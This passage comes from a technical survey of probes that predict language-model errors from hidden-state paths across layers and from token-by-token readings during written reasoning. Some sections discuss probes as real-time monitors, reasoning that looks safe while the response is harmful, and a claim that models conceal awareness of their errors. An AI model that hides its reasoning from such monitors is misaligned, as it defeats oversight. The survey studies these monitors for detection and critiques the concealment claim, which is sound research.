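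This limits what a probe can do in a product whose users ask about anything. Azizian and colleagues tried to keep probes from approving more than 30% of wrong answers on an unfamiliar task by adjusting the score above which an answer counts as correct. With the default threshold, the probes approved 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. Ordinary conformal prediction lowered the average to 25%, but the rate was still at least 47% in the worst fifth of cases. A stricter version designed for multiple tasks lowered the average to 9%, but the probes then recognised only 24% of the right answers.

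## Classifiers that follow hidden states from layer to layer

A probe on a single hidden state ignores how the model arrived at that state. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, and very different updates can add up to the same total. A model might move steadily towards "Canberra" from the early layers on, or it might lean towards "Sydney" for most of the network and switch near the end. If both runs finish with similar hidden states and give "Canberra" the same probability, they differ only in the path they took. Researchers who study this path, the layer trajectory, hope that it reveals which answers are shaky. (Other probes follow a model from token to token as it writes, a method covered later.)

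Subtracting each hidden state from the next one gives the update between them, so the path adds no information to the full set of hidden states. A classifier that reads the path can therefore outperform one that reads every hidden state only by leaving out something unhelpful. With fewer inputs, it might learn more from limited training data. It might also transfer better to new tasks if the topic and wording of a question stay roughly constant from layer to layer, because subtraction would then remove them.

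### The geometry of feed-forward updates

Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, give models questions with four options and record what each layer's feed-forward block adds at the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses its letter. They chose feed-forward blocks because earlier research had linked them to the storage and recall of facts. If m₁, m₂ and so on are these updates, the running sum after layer ℓ is

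s_ℓ = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_ℓ.

This sum is not the hidden state, since it omits everything the attention blocks add.

For example, a network with three layers and vectors of two numbers might make the updates (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 2). The lengths of the updates add up to 2 + 1.41 + 2.24 = 5.65, but the endpoint, (2, 3), is √(2² + 3²) = 3.61 from the start. Dividing 3.61 by 5.65 gives a coherence of 0.64. Three equal updates of (0.67, 1) would reach the same endpoint in a straight line, with a coherence of 1. The table shows the coherence and several other features of the example path.

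| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Running sum | (2, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Share of path covered so far | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Cosine between update and previous update | – | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Cosine between update and previous running sum | – | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| Cosine between update and endpoint | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Coherence so far | 1 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

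Eusebi and colleagues compute eleven features in four groups at every layer. The first group describes how the model distributes its updates over the layers, including the size of each update relative to the average. The second describes the local shape of the path. In the example, the third update points slightly away from the previous running sum, so it partly undoes what came before. The third group compares each update and running sum with the endpoint, and the fourth contains only coherence. Doubling the length of every update would leave all the features unchanged. Some of them overlap, and two always have the same value.

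The classifier is a logistic regression that predicts the chance of an error, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to exactly zero. It receives each feature twice, once as it is and once multiplied by p, the probability the model gives to its chosen letter:

predicted chance of error = σ(w · φ + v · (pφ) + b),

where φ is the list of features from all layers. The total weight on a feature is w + pv, so it changes with the model's confidence. If a sharp turn has w = 0.5 and v = 2, its weight is 2.4 when the model is 95% confident and 1.3 when it is 40% confident. The researchers' reasoning is that a sharp turn is a stronger warning when the model appears certain.

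They score the classifier by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which measures how useful it would be to a system that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. To compute AURC, sort n answers from most to least confident, then average the error rates among the top one, the top two and so on:

AURC = (1/n) Σ (errors among the k most confident answers)/k, for k from 1 to n.

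If only the third of four answers is wrong, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.15. It would be 0.06 if the wrong answer came last and 0.52 if it came first, so lower is better. AURC also depends on how often the model is right, since sorting the answers at random gives an AURC equal, on average, to the overall error rate. It is therefore fair for comparing two confidence measures on the same answers, but not for comparing two models.

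The usual measure of confidence in multiple choice is the maximum output probability, p. Eusebi and colleagues compared their classifier with p on five tasks and nine models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. The classifier had a better AURC in 41 of the 45 cases and was at most 0.2 points worse in the other four (AURC is multiplied by 100 here). It helped most where p was poor at predicting whether an answer was correct. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, it lowered AURC from 50.5 to 28.7 for Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 11.1 to 10.9 for Qwen2.5-14B. A version of the classifier that didn't use p still beat the baseline in 35 cases.

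The eleven features compare less favourably with a classifier that reads the hidden states at every layer. The paper reports that they match or outperform it in 24 cases, but this counts a deficit of up to one point as a match. Based on the numbers in the paper's appendix, they did as well or better in only 10 cases. On HaluSum, in which the model picks a document summary from four options, they did worse for all nine models, by 2.8 to 14.5 points, though they also improved greatly on output probability in this task. The hidden states evidently contain much information about these errors that the features miss.

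In exchange, the features show what the classifier relies on. For Qwen2.5-14B on HaluSum, the classifier treated unusually large updates in the last quarter of the network as signs of error, and updates that agreed with the running sum as signs of a right answer. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, the weights were smaller and more spread out, and the largest, halfway through the network, was on movement at right angles to the endpoint. The patterns thus depend on the task, much as the directions found by ordinary probes do. Eusebi and colleagues fitted a separate classifier for every model and task. In preliminary tests that left one dataset out of training, the classifier beat output probability on that dataset in only some cases. They tested only multiple-choice questions, where a single token position determines the answer.

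### Other measurements of the path

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, try to measure whether attention or the feed-forward block drives each update. For one token and one layer, they average the attention scores that the token gives to the tokens in its context. They then measure how far the layer's update points along the hidden state of each of those tokens and convert the results into shares with a softmax. The ICR score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these shares and the attention scores. For two distributions P and Q with midpoint M = (P + Q)/2, the divergence is

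JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M),

which is 0 when the distributions are identical. A low score means that the update points towards the tokens the model attended to, which the researchers interpret as a sign that attention is in charge. They interpret a high score as a sign that the feed-forward block is adding stored knowledge.

The ICR Probe takes one average score per layer and feeds these scores to a small neural network trained on labelled answers. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.84 and was the highest of six methods in 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had the highest AUROC in the other two, both on TriviaQA. Testing on a dataset not used in training lowered the ICR Probe's AUROC by 8.6% on average, compared with 10.2% for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier.

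However, one of the paper's own experiments casts doubt on the explanation. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention scores with equal values for every token, AUROC on Gemma-2 fell only slightly, from 0.80–0.84 to 0.77–0.80. Most of the signal therefore came from how evenly the update spread over the tokens' hidden states, rather than from its agreement with attention.

Chain-of-embedding needs no labels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average the hidden states of all the tokens in an answer at each layer, which gives one path from h₀ to h_L. Their simpler score is

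(1/L) Σ [ ‖h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ‖ / ‖h_L − h₀‖ − angle(h_ℓ, h_{ℓ+1}) / angle(h₀, h_L) ].

The first fraction, summed over the layers, is the length of the path divided by the distance from start to finish, which is the reciprocal of coherence. A high score therefore indicates a path that is long relative to that distance, with small changes of angle. A second version treats each step as an arrow with a length and an angle and averages the arrows, which makes it less sensitive to extreme values. On mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, the simpler score had an AUROC of 0.38, which is worse than guessing, while the arrow version had 0.77.

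Across seven models, two of them with more than 70 billion parameters, the arrow version averaged 0.75 on mathematics and 0.64 to 0.65 on reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension. The best of ten other label-free measures averaged 0.66 on mathematics and 0.55 to 0.59 on the other three. This is respectable for a method without training, but the comparison included no trained probes.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that right answers took longer detours than wrong ones. In Eusebi and colleagues' classifier for HaluSum, straighter paths counted as a sign of a right answer. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the first path is built from whole hidden states averaged over a written answer and the second from feed-forward updates added up at one token. But together they give reason to doubt any general rule that a straighter path means a right answer.

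A further group of methods translates the path into words. The logit lens, introduced in 2020 by a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist, applies the model's output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

p_ℓ = softmax(W · norm(h_ℓ)),

where norm is the model's final rescaling and W is the matrix it normally uses only after the last layer. The result is the probability the model would give to each next token if it stopped at layer ℓ. It might be 0.1 for "Canberra" after layer 15 and 0.7 after layer 25. As *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) notes, these readings can be biased in the middle of the network. A later method called the tuned lens corrects for this with a separate trained translation for each layer.

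*TriLens* (2026) applies the logit lens to the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream at each layer, and trains a linear classifier on the entropy of the three resulting distributions. Uncertainty often falls with depth in correct continuations, while in hallucinated ones it more often rises again partway through the layers.

*Belief-Trajectory Energy* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the logit lens's distribution changes from one layer to the next, again with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the probabilities of two tokens change from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.10. Its maximum is ln 2, about 0.69. The score is the average divergence over a text's tokens and the model's middle layers, so it requires no training. On four sets of reasoning problems, its correlation with the problems' difficulty levels ranged from 0.33 to 0.66.

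Familiarity also affects the score. After Ying and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on solutions to competition mathematics problems, the score fell by 22% on competition problems and by 17% on easier school problems, and the harder set then had the lower score. They scored only official solutions in these tests, so the experiments don't show whether the measure can separate right answers from wrong ones.

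| Method | What it tracks | Needs labelled answers? | What it was tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward features | Size and direction of feed-forward updates at one token | Yes | Errors in multiple choice |
| ICR Probe | Agreement between updates and attention | Yes | Hallucinations in short answers |
| Chain-of-embedding | Length and angles of the path, averaged over the answer | No | Errors in written answers |
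| Belief-Trajectory Energy | Changes in logit-lens predictions | No (as a single score) | Difficulty of problems |

### Movement and position

In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) tested whether simple measures of how the hidden state moves from layer to layer work across tasks. They used its speed, acceleration, curvature and total path length separately to pick the right answer from a set of candidates. Speed did best on Llama 3.1 8B, but no measure consistently matched the accuracy of the model's own probabilities, and the results for Qwen2.5-14B were even less consistent.

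They then trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, on the full update vectors for every token and layer. They trained it on one dataset and tested it on eight others. In the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, its average accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets was 1 to 12 percentage points higher than that of a linear probe at the middle layer for all eight training sets. A network that received the same updates without their order scored 4 to 6 points lower on unfamiliar data in the three cases the researchers tried.

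The recurrent network's advantage over the linear probe could come from the updates or from the network being a more powerful classifier. To separate the two explanations, Damirchi and colleagues trained the same network on hidden states. The hidden states transferred better than updates when the training set was ARC-Challenge, a collection of difficult school science questions (84% against 79%), and about equally well when it was the easier version of that collection. They transferred worse only after training on OpenBookQA (70% against 77%). Much of the advantage over the linear probe therefore probably comes from using all the layers and tokens.

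*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports a case where discarding position lowers accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a linear probe of one hidden state picked the right answer 68.6% of the time, compared with 62.2% for Damirchi and colleagues' network. The same network had scored 82% on that dataset in the original paper, so its performance appears to depend heavily on details of the set-up. One advantage of the updates was that they revealed much less about the wording of the answer.

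To address this, the paper combines the updates with limited information about position. One component records which of 128 learned regions the hidden state falls in, and another records the state's direction, but not its length, at six middle layers. Trained on ARC-Challenge, the combination averaged 75% on seven reasoning datasets not used in training, against 63% for the updates alone and 64% for the linear probe. Position and updates seem to provide complementary information, at least in choosing among supplied answers.

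### How an answer takes shape

The classifiers above can be used to find signs of error in the path of hidden states, but they don't show where the path leads. Rana (2026) studied this in *The Shape of Wisdom*, using 2,256 factual questions that share 62 answers, which are countries, cities, languages and sports. For example, Argentina is the answer to "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" and to many questions about other people, towns and films. Rana gave the questions to four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt after every layer.

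For each answer and layer, Rana computed an answer centroid by averaging the hidden states of all the questions to which the model gave that answer. If a model wrongly replies "Chile" to a question about an Argentine, that question counts towards the centroid for Chile. Rana computed the centroids from questions about half of the people, towns and other subjects, and used questions about the other half for testing.

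Readability is the share of test questions whose hidden state is closer to the centroid of the answer the model gave than to any other centroid of the same kind. Rana first rescales the states, because otherwise a few very large dimensions would determine every distance. In each model, readability jumped at a single layer.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
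| Layer of the jump | 15 of 32 | 20 of 28 | 26 of 42 | 10 of 16 |
| Readability one layer earlier | 32% | 28% | 35% | 35% |
| Readability at the jump | 71% | 67% | 83% | 74% |
| Highest readability | 94% | 92% | 92% | 86% |

Randomly assigning the answers to the wrong questions gave 6 to 8%, and a method that used only the spelling of the question gave 11 to 18%. States before the jump therefore already contain some information about the answer, possibly because a name suggests a country before the model has retrieved the fact. The jump was much smaller for sports (7 to 19 percentage points) than for the other kinds of answer (41 to 52).

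Several tests suggest that a centroid represents more than a type of question or an output word. Centroids built from questions about people's citizenship also identified countries in questions about towns and films. Rewording the questions made almost no difference, and neither did removing from every hidden state the directions the model uses to output the names of the answers. The centroids might still reflect a plan to say a particular word, because such a plan could lie along other directions.

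The centroids reflect the answer the model gives, whether or not it is true. When two models disagreed about a question, each model's hidden state was usually nearer to the centroid of its own answer. Late in the network, centroids built from true answers identified the true answer for only 61 to 75% of test questions, while the ordinary centroids identified the model's answer for 86 to 94%. This evidence suggests that if a model believes Sydney is Australia's capital, its hidden state would move to the "Sydney" centroid just as it would for a correct answer.

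To test whether the model uses this information, Rana took questions that the models had answered wrongly and changed the hidden state at one layer to

h′ = h + (centroid of the right answer − centroid of the given answer).

At 90% of the way through the network, moving the hidden state towards the right answer's centroid produced that answer in 83 to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Moving the state the same distance in a random direction changed the reply in 14 to 34% of cases but produced the right answer in only 2 to 4%. Before the jump in readability, moving the state towards the right centroid corrected at most 1% of the answers.

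The early moves were smaller because the centroids start close together and spread apart with depth, so Rana enlarged them in Llama-3.2-1B. Before the jump, a move equal to 44% of the state's typical length corrected at most 4% of answers, the same as a random move of that size. At the layer of the jump, a move of only 17% of the typical length corrected 36% of answers. Size alone therefore does not explain why early moves fail. Very late moves are harder to interpret because they may write the answer almost directly into the output.

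Moving a hidden state can steer the model towards a wrong answer as well as a right one. Moving it towards a third answer, chosen at random, produced that answer in 82 to 95% of cases. When the model had answered a question correctly, moving the state to another answer's centroid made the model give that answer in 68 to 89% of cases. Using the method to correct errors therefore requires someone who already knows the right answer to choose the destination.

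In some errors, the hidden state still shows signs of the right answer. Rana calls an error a near miss if the model picks the right option when the same question is multiple choice, in at least three of four orderings of the options. Near misses made up 52 to 60% of errors in the three larger models and 6% in the smallest. At the layer of the jump, the right answer's centroid was typically the nearest or second nearest to the hidden state in near misses, and the fourth to eighth nearest in other errors. This rank separated near misses from other errors with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82. The right answer's rank in the final output did about as well (0.77 to 0.82), but the probability of the model's own reply did worse (0.49 to 0.66). Computing either rank requires the right answer, so the ranks help explain errors but can't detect them when the model is in use.

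### Similar curves for right and wrong answers

If wrong answers took a different path through the layers, the model's preference for its chosen answer should also grow differently from layer to layer. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) tested this in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, using five models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and 11 multiple-choice datasets. They used the tuned lens to compute, at each layer, the probability of the option the model would eventually choose, and averaged the curves separately for right and wrong answers.

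The two curves rose sharply at the same layers in every model. The curve for wrong answers then stayed lower but had much the same shape. Kim and colleagues also recorded the layer from which the model's choice no longer changed. The distributions of these layers had similar peaks for right and wrong answers. Of the 85 correlations in their table between being wrong and reaching this layer later, 81 were positive, but all were below 0.5 and about two thirds were below 0.3. They conclude that simple methods of this kind may not be enough to detect uncertainty.

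*The Shape of Wisdom* fits this result well. A tuned-lens curve for the chosen option shows how strongly the model favours the answer it is about to give, and Rana found that wrong answers settle near their centroids just as right ones do. Both studies also found that the answer appears suddenly.

The trajectory classifiers' success is harder to reconcile with similar curves, but the two findings concern different quantities. Kim and colleagues track one number per layer, which reflects only the part of the hidden state that affects the choice between letters. Eusebi and colleagues' features describe the whole feed-forward update, and their classifier learns from labelled errors which combinations of features matter for a particular model and task. A combination can separate two groups even if each measurement alone looks similar in both. The weak correlations with later settling could also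 contribute. Where output probability was already a good guide, the classifier's gains were often less than one point of AURC, so the two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

The kind of error probably matters too. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) compared successful recall with errors about facts that the model had encoded, and found that the curves did differ. Under the logit lens, right answers emerged earlier, while wrong ones became readable only in the last two layers. Kim and colleagues included all wrong answers, whether or not the model had encoded the fact. Averaging the two kinds of error could hide a late switch that occurs in only one of them.

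The lower curve for wrong answers could also mean that a trajectory classifier mostly recovers the model's final confidence indirectly. Eusebi and colleagues addressed this by grouping answers with similar output probabilities. Within nearly all the groups, their classifier still separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probability did, so the path does seem to add information. Running the tuned lens on the same groups, with near misses separated from other errors, would show whether that information appears in the model's changing preference between answers or only in other parts of the updates.

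## Classifiers that follow a model through its written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes for thousands of tokens. A probe can take a reading at each token, and the readings form a time series called the token trajectory. If a probe's estimate of the chance of error rose from 0.3 to 0.9 while a model worked on a problem, a monitor could stop the model before it answered.

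A probe's reading at a single token is too unstable to follow a model through its reasoning. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that the output of a probe on the current token changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is probably because a hidden state mainly serves to predict the next token, which takes little information about the final answer at a comma or halfway through a number. A forum post, *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, describes linear probes trained to pick the correct answer to 500 two-choice questions from single tokens of Gemma-3 27B's reasoning. The reasoning averaged 260 tokens, and the probes stayed near chance until the last 40 and matched the model's accuracy only in the last ten.

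### Building the series

Chrabąszcz and colleagues steady the readings by pooling, which means combining the hidden states of all the tokens so far. At each layer, a small neural network φ converts every token's hidden state into a shorter vector. For each number in that vector, the probe keeps the highest value reached up to token t, and a linear classifier turns the result into a score:

u_t = max(φ(h₁), …, φ(h_t)), s_t = w · u_t + b.

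The example in the table uses five tokens, each with a vector of two numbers. The weights are (3, −2) and b = −1. In the last two rows, the function σ converts the score to a probability.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted vector | (0.2, 0.1) | (1.0, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.5) |
| Running maximum | (0.2, 0.1) | (1.0, 0.3) | (1.0, 0.3) | (1.0, 0.9) | (1.0, 0.9) |
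| Probability from running maximum | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Probability from current token only | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The probability can fall even though the running maximum never does. It falls at token 4 because the second number, which has a negative weight, reaches a new high. The peak at token 2 stays in the running maximum however the text continues, so later tokens can outweigh this early evidence of an error but cannot remove it.

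The method repeats this at 12 to 14 layers and combines their scores with learned weights, p_t = σ(α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + c), which saves a search for the best layer. These probes are large, with 46 to 86 million parameters. On harmful responses, a version with a single linear conversion at each layer scored only about one point lower with roughly a quarter of the parameters. (A point here is 0.01 of AUROC.)

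A second classifier then takes 55 features that describe the shape of the series over the prompt and the reasoning, such as its average, slope and largest fall from a peak. In the example, the pooled series averages 0.61, falls by 0.25 from its peak and crosses its average twice. The classifier is a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compare it with a "static" probe, which is the last value of the same series.

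The two classifiers learn from different labels. The first trains on existing texts inserted into a fixed template, with labels from the source dataset. The second trains on series recorded while the model does its own work, labelled by how that work turned out.

### Forecasting errors in mathematics

For mathematics, the researchers trained the first classifier on ProcessBench, a collection of worked solutions with their errors marked. They tested how well the method predicted whether a model's final answer would be wrong, using seven models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and MATH, which contains competition problems.

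The static probe had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K. When the second classifier was trained on six of MATH's seven categories and tested on the seventh, it gained 6.3 points on average and did better in 38 of 49 cases. The two Gemma models gained most (16 and 14 points), the four Qwen models gained 3 to 7, and the Llama model lost 3. Only eight of the 49 differences were statistically significant on their own, seven of them for one Gemma model. The more accurate models sometimes made as few as six errors in a category, so those tests had little power.

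The gain mostly disappeared when the second classifier was trained on one dataset and tested on the other. It did not improve on the static probe for any of the five Qwen and Llama models in either direction, and on GSM8K it did substantially worse. For the Gemma models, whose static probes were the weakest on GSM8K, it gained 24.3 and 56.6 points on that dataset. An earlier draft reported the opposite ordering because it cross-validated on the test dataset and took the best of three classifiers in each case.

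Across the seven models, the gain on GSM8K had a correlation of −0.93 with the static probe's AUROC. This is less informative than it seems, because the gain is the second classifier's score minus the static probe's, so the correlation will be negative whenever the second classifier's scores vary less than the probe's. An AUROC of 0.31 also means the probe ranks cases backwards, and reversing it would give 0.69. Gains measured from such a low baseline overstate how much new information the series contains.

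The forecasts worked early in the reasoning. Using the first 5% of it, the second classifier had an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.84 using all of it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues take this as a sign that instability appears almost at once. But the features also cover the prompt, so the classifier may have detected a hard question before the model had done much reasoning. A real-time monitor also couldn't use a 5% cutoff, because the total length isn't known until the reasoning ends. With a cutoff at a fixed number of tokens, AUROC was 0.78 after 50 tokens and 0.83 after 4,000.

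### What pooling and shape contribute

The same researchers ran larger experiments on whether a response would be harmful, which help separate the effects of the method's parts. Averaged over 28 combinations of model and training data, AUROC was 0.93 with the running maximum, 0.91 with a running average and 0.72 with the last token alone. Pooling therefore matters far more than the type of pooling. Some of the last-token probe's deficit comes from its training data, since it averaged 0.71 when trained on templates and 0.86 when trained on the models' own messages.

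Templates worked better for pooled probes. For the Qwen and Llama models, pooled probes trained on templates came within three points of probes trained on the model's own messages, which are expensive to generate and label. For the two Gemma models, they fell 10 and 12 points short.

In the 34 of 112 tests where the static probe scored below 0.70, the second classifier always did better, by an average of 21.7 points. Its average gain was zero where the static probe scored at least 0.80. Unlike the static probe, however, the second classifier had learned from labelled examples of the model's own behaviour. Pooled probes trained directly on such examples averaged 0.96 on the main test set, about the same as the second classifier. The shape of the series may therefore be an easy way to use new labels, but contain little that a well-trained pooled probe would miss.

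Monitoring matters most when the written reasoning and the answer don't match. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found 508 cases in which the reasoning read as safe but the response was harmful. At a threshold that flagged 5% of safe responses, the static probe caught 38.4% of these cases and the trajectory classifier caught 42.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Finished statements and running alarms

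*HD-NDEs* (2025) also uses every token, but judges a statement only once it is complete. It was designed for sentences that go wrong early and end in the same words as a true sentence, which leaves their last hidden states nearly identical. The method treats the last-layer hidden states as points on a continuous curve and fits a differential equation:

z(t) = z(0) + ∫ f(s, z(s)) ds, with s running from 0 to t.

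The method computes the starting point z(0) from the hidden states, and a neural network f gives the curve's rate of change. A second version lets each new hidden state alter the curve as it arrives, and a third adds random noise. A linear classifier then converts the curve into a probability that the whole statement is false.

The baselines included P(True), output probabilities and trained classifiers such as Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and the exact-answer probe from Orgad and colleagues. On pairs of true and false statements that differed by only a word or two, the new method improved AUROC by more than 14% on average over the trained classifiers. When all were trained on companies, scientific facts and cities and tested on inventions, the new method's three versions scored 0.80 to 0.84, and the trained classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69. The trained classifiers came within six points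 of the new method on question-answering data, where the researchers had deliberately paired right answers with wrong ones that were worded very differently. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier reads only the last token, so much of the advantage on the harder pairs could come from using the whole sentence rather than from the differential equations.

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses two probes to detect hallucinations while the model is still writing. After every sentence, one probe estimates whether that sentence introduced an error, and the other estimates whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong overall. Both read a weighted average of the sentence's hidden states in which the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. Claude 4.5 supplied the training labels, guided by whether the final answer was right.

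For single sentences, AUROC was 0.87 to 0.93 across three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.82 to 0.91 for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. In Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell from about 0.89 in the first third of the reasoning to 0.82 in the last. The overall score at the final sentence is used to judge the answer. Its AUROCs were as follows.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
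|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues' overall score | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Average of all hidden states so far | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| LLM-Check | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| ICR Probe | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

The classifier has a large advantage over simple averaging only for Llama. It judged 78% of Llama's answers correctly, but 73% of those answers were wrong, so always predicting an error would have been nearly as accurate.

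Lu and colleagues also observe that the overall score rises quickly after an error and falls slowly after a correction. This may reflect how the probe was trained as much as the model itself. Their loss function adds a penalty when the overall score is lower than the single-sentence alarm, but none when it is higher, so the penalty can push the overall score up but not down.

### Forecasts and beliefs

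A series of probe readings can predict the final answer without tracking what the model believes, because the model may have already written the answer. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, checked 1,557 answers to logic questions and found that 56% stated the correct conclusion before the line reserved for the final answer. A probe placed just before that line might only be detecting the conclusion already written. *Why2Speak* (2026) gives the same warning about probes at the end of a model's reasoning. Its probe for the model's eventual decision had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 at the one-quarter, halfway and three-quarter marks, about the same as a text-only baseline at 0.63, but reached 0.98 at the end.

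Early readings avoid this problem, but they can still reflect the difficulty of the question. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, predicted errors on MATH problems from the first step of Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning. A hidden-state probe had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier based on word frequencies in the same step. They conclude that the model conceals its awareness of the error. But the comparison is uneven because the hidden state also reflects the question, while the text classifier used only the first step. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that this early result has no control for difficulty.

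Kirin compared a probe with a stronger text-based baseline, a fine-tuned language model. The probed model was Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for every token. From the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in answers that had not yet stated a conclusion, the probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for token probabilities. The probe detected more than the difficulty of the question, since it also scored the right answer higher in 74% of pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. But the language model fine-tuned on the same 48 tokens predicted success about as well as the probe, so much of what the probe detected was evidently present in the text.

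Chrabąszcz and colleagues' own text reader performed worse. They gave the reasoning to Qwen3-8B and asked whether the final answer would be correct. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on right and wrong answers, was 52 to 58% on the two mathematics datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen3-8B had no training for the task and did not see the question separately, so its poor result is weak evidence of what the text contains.

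A probe can get closer to measuring belief by predicting which answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is right. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for multiple-choice questions with DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), both much larger than the models usually studied in this research. Linear probes of single tokens were near chance, as in the forum post, but probes that learned which earlier tokens to weight most heavily worked. This suggests that the information is spread over the text, and that a failed single-token probe is poor evidence that a model has not settled on an answer.

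On MMLU, these probes could identify the model's eventual answer early, well before a second language model reading the reasoning reported that the first had committed to one. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy and the reader's rose almost together for DeepSeek-R1, while GPT-OSS still showed a gap. The reader was told to abstain unless the reasoning indicated an answer, so its delay shows that the model had not yet disclosed its choice, and a reader free to guess might have predicted it sooner. Forced answers are better evidence that the choice already existed. When the reasoning on MMLU was cut short and the model had to answer at once, its answer also usually matched the eventual one from early on.

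The probe's prediction sometimes changed along with the text. On a question about Python, it reached 90% confidence in an answer that is correct for Python 2, then switched when the reasoning turned to Python 3. Boppana and colleagues found that such shifts did not consistently come before or after the model wrote that it was reconsidering.

A probe can accurately predict that a final answer will be wrong without locating the mistake. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) distinguishes wrong attempts that were unrecoverable from the start, those that stayed recoverable throughout, and those that became unrecoverable partway. All three get the same final-answer label, so a sudden rise in the score of a probe trained on such labels does not necessarily mark the step where the reasoning failed.

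## Tests that ask the same question through different prompt templates

Researchers can also test knowledge through a model's answers alone. If a model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it should give that answer whether the prompt is a question, a sentence to complete or a list of options. Reordering the options or changing the examples before the question should not affect its answer either. Sampling agreement shows whether the answer stays the same across random samples from one prompt, while template tests also vary the prompt.

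### The procedure

1. Choose a fact with one accepted answer, and list the forms that answer can take.
2. Write several templates that ask for it, with different wordings, examples, option orders or answer formats. Check that they all ask the same question.
3. Under each template, sample several answers.
4. Grade each answer as right or wrong, and group the wrong ones by meaning.
5. Compute accuracy (the share of right answers) and agreement (the share of the most common answer), both within each template and over all of them.

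The table gives invented results for four questions about capitals, with eight answers under each of four templates. The first four columns of numbers show how many answers were right. All the wrong answers to a question name the same city.

| Country (capital) | Plain question | Sentence to complete | Four options | Question after examples | Accuracy | Agreement within templates | Agreement overall |
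|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (Ottawa) | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Australia (Canberra) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Turkey (Ankara) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Myanmar (Naypyidaw) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Accuracy is the same for Australia and Turkey, but for Australia the model repeats one answer within each template and changes it between templates, while for Turkey its answers vary within every template. A test that used only the plain question would have rated Australia's capital as perfectly known. For Myanmar, the model gives the former capital, Yangon, all 32 times, so its answers agree perfectly and the error can be found only by checking them against the reference answer. *RoParQ* (2025) has the same problem because it bases its consistency score on the standard deviation of accuracy over three wordings of a question,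 which is zero whether a model is always right or always wrong.

### Grading how well a model knows a fact

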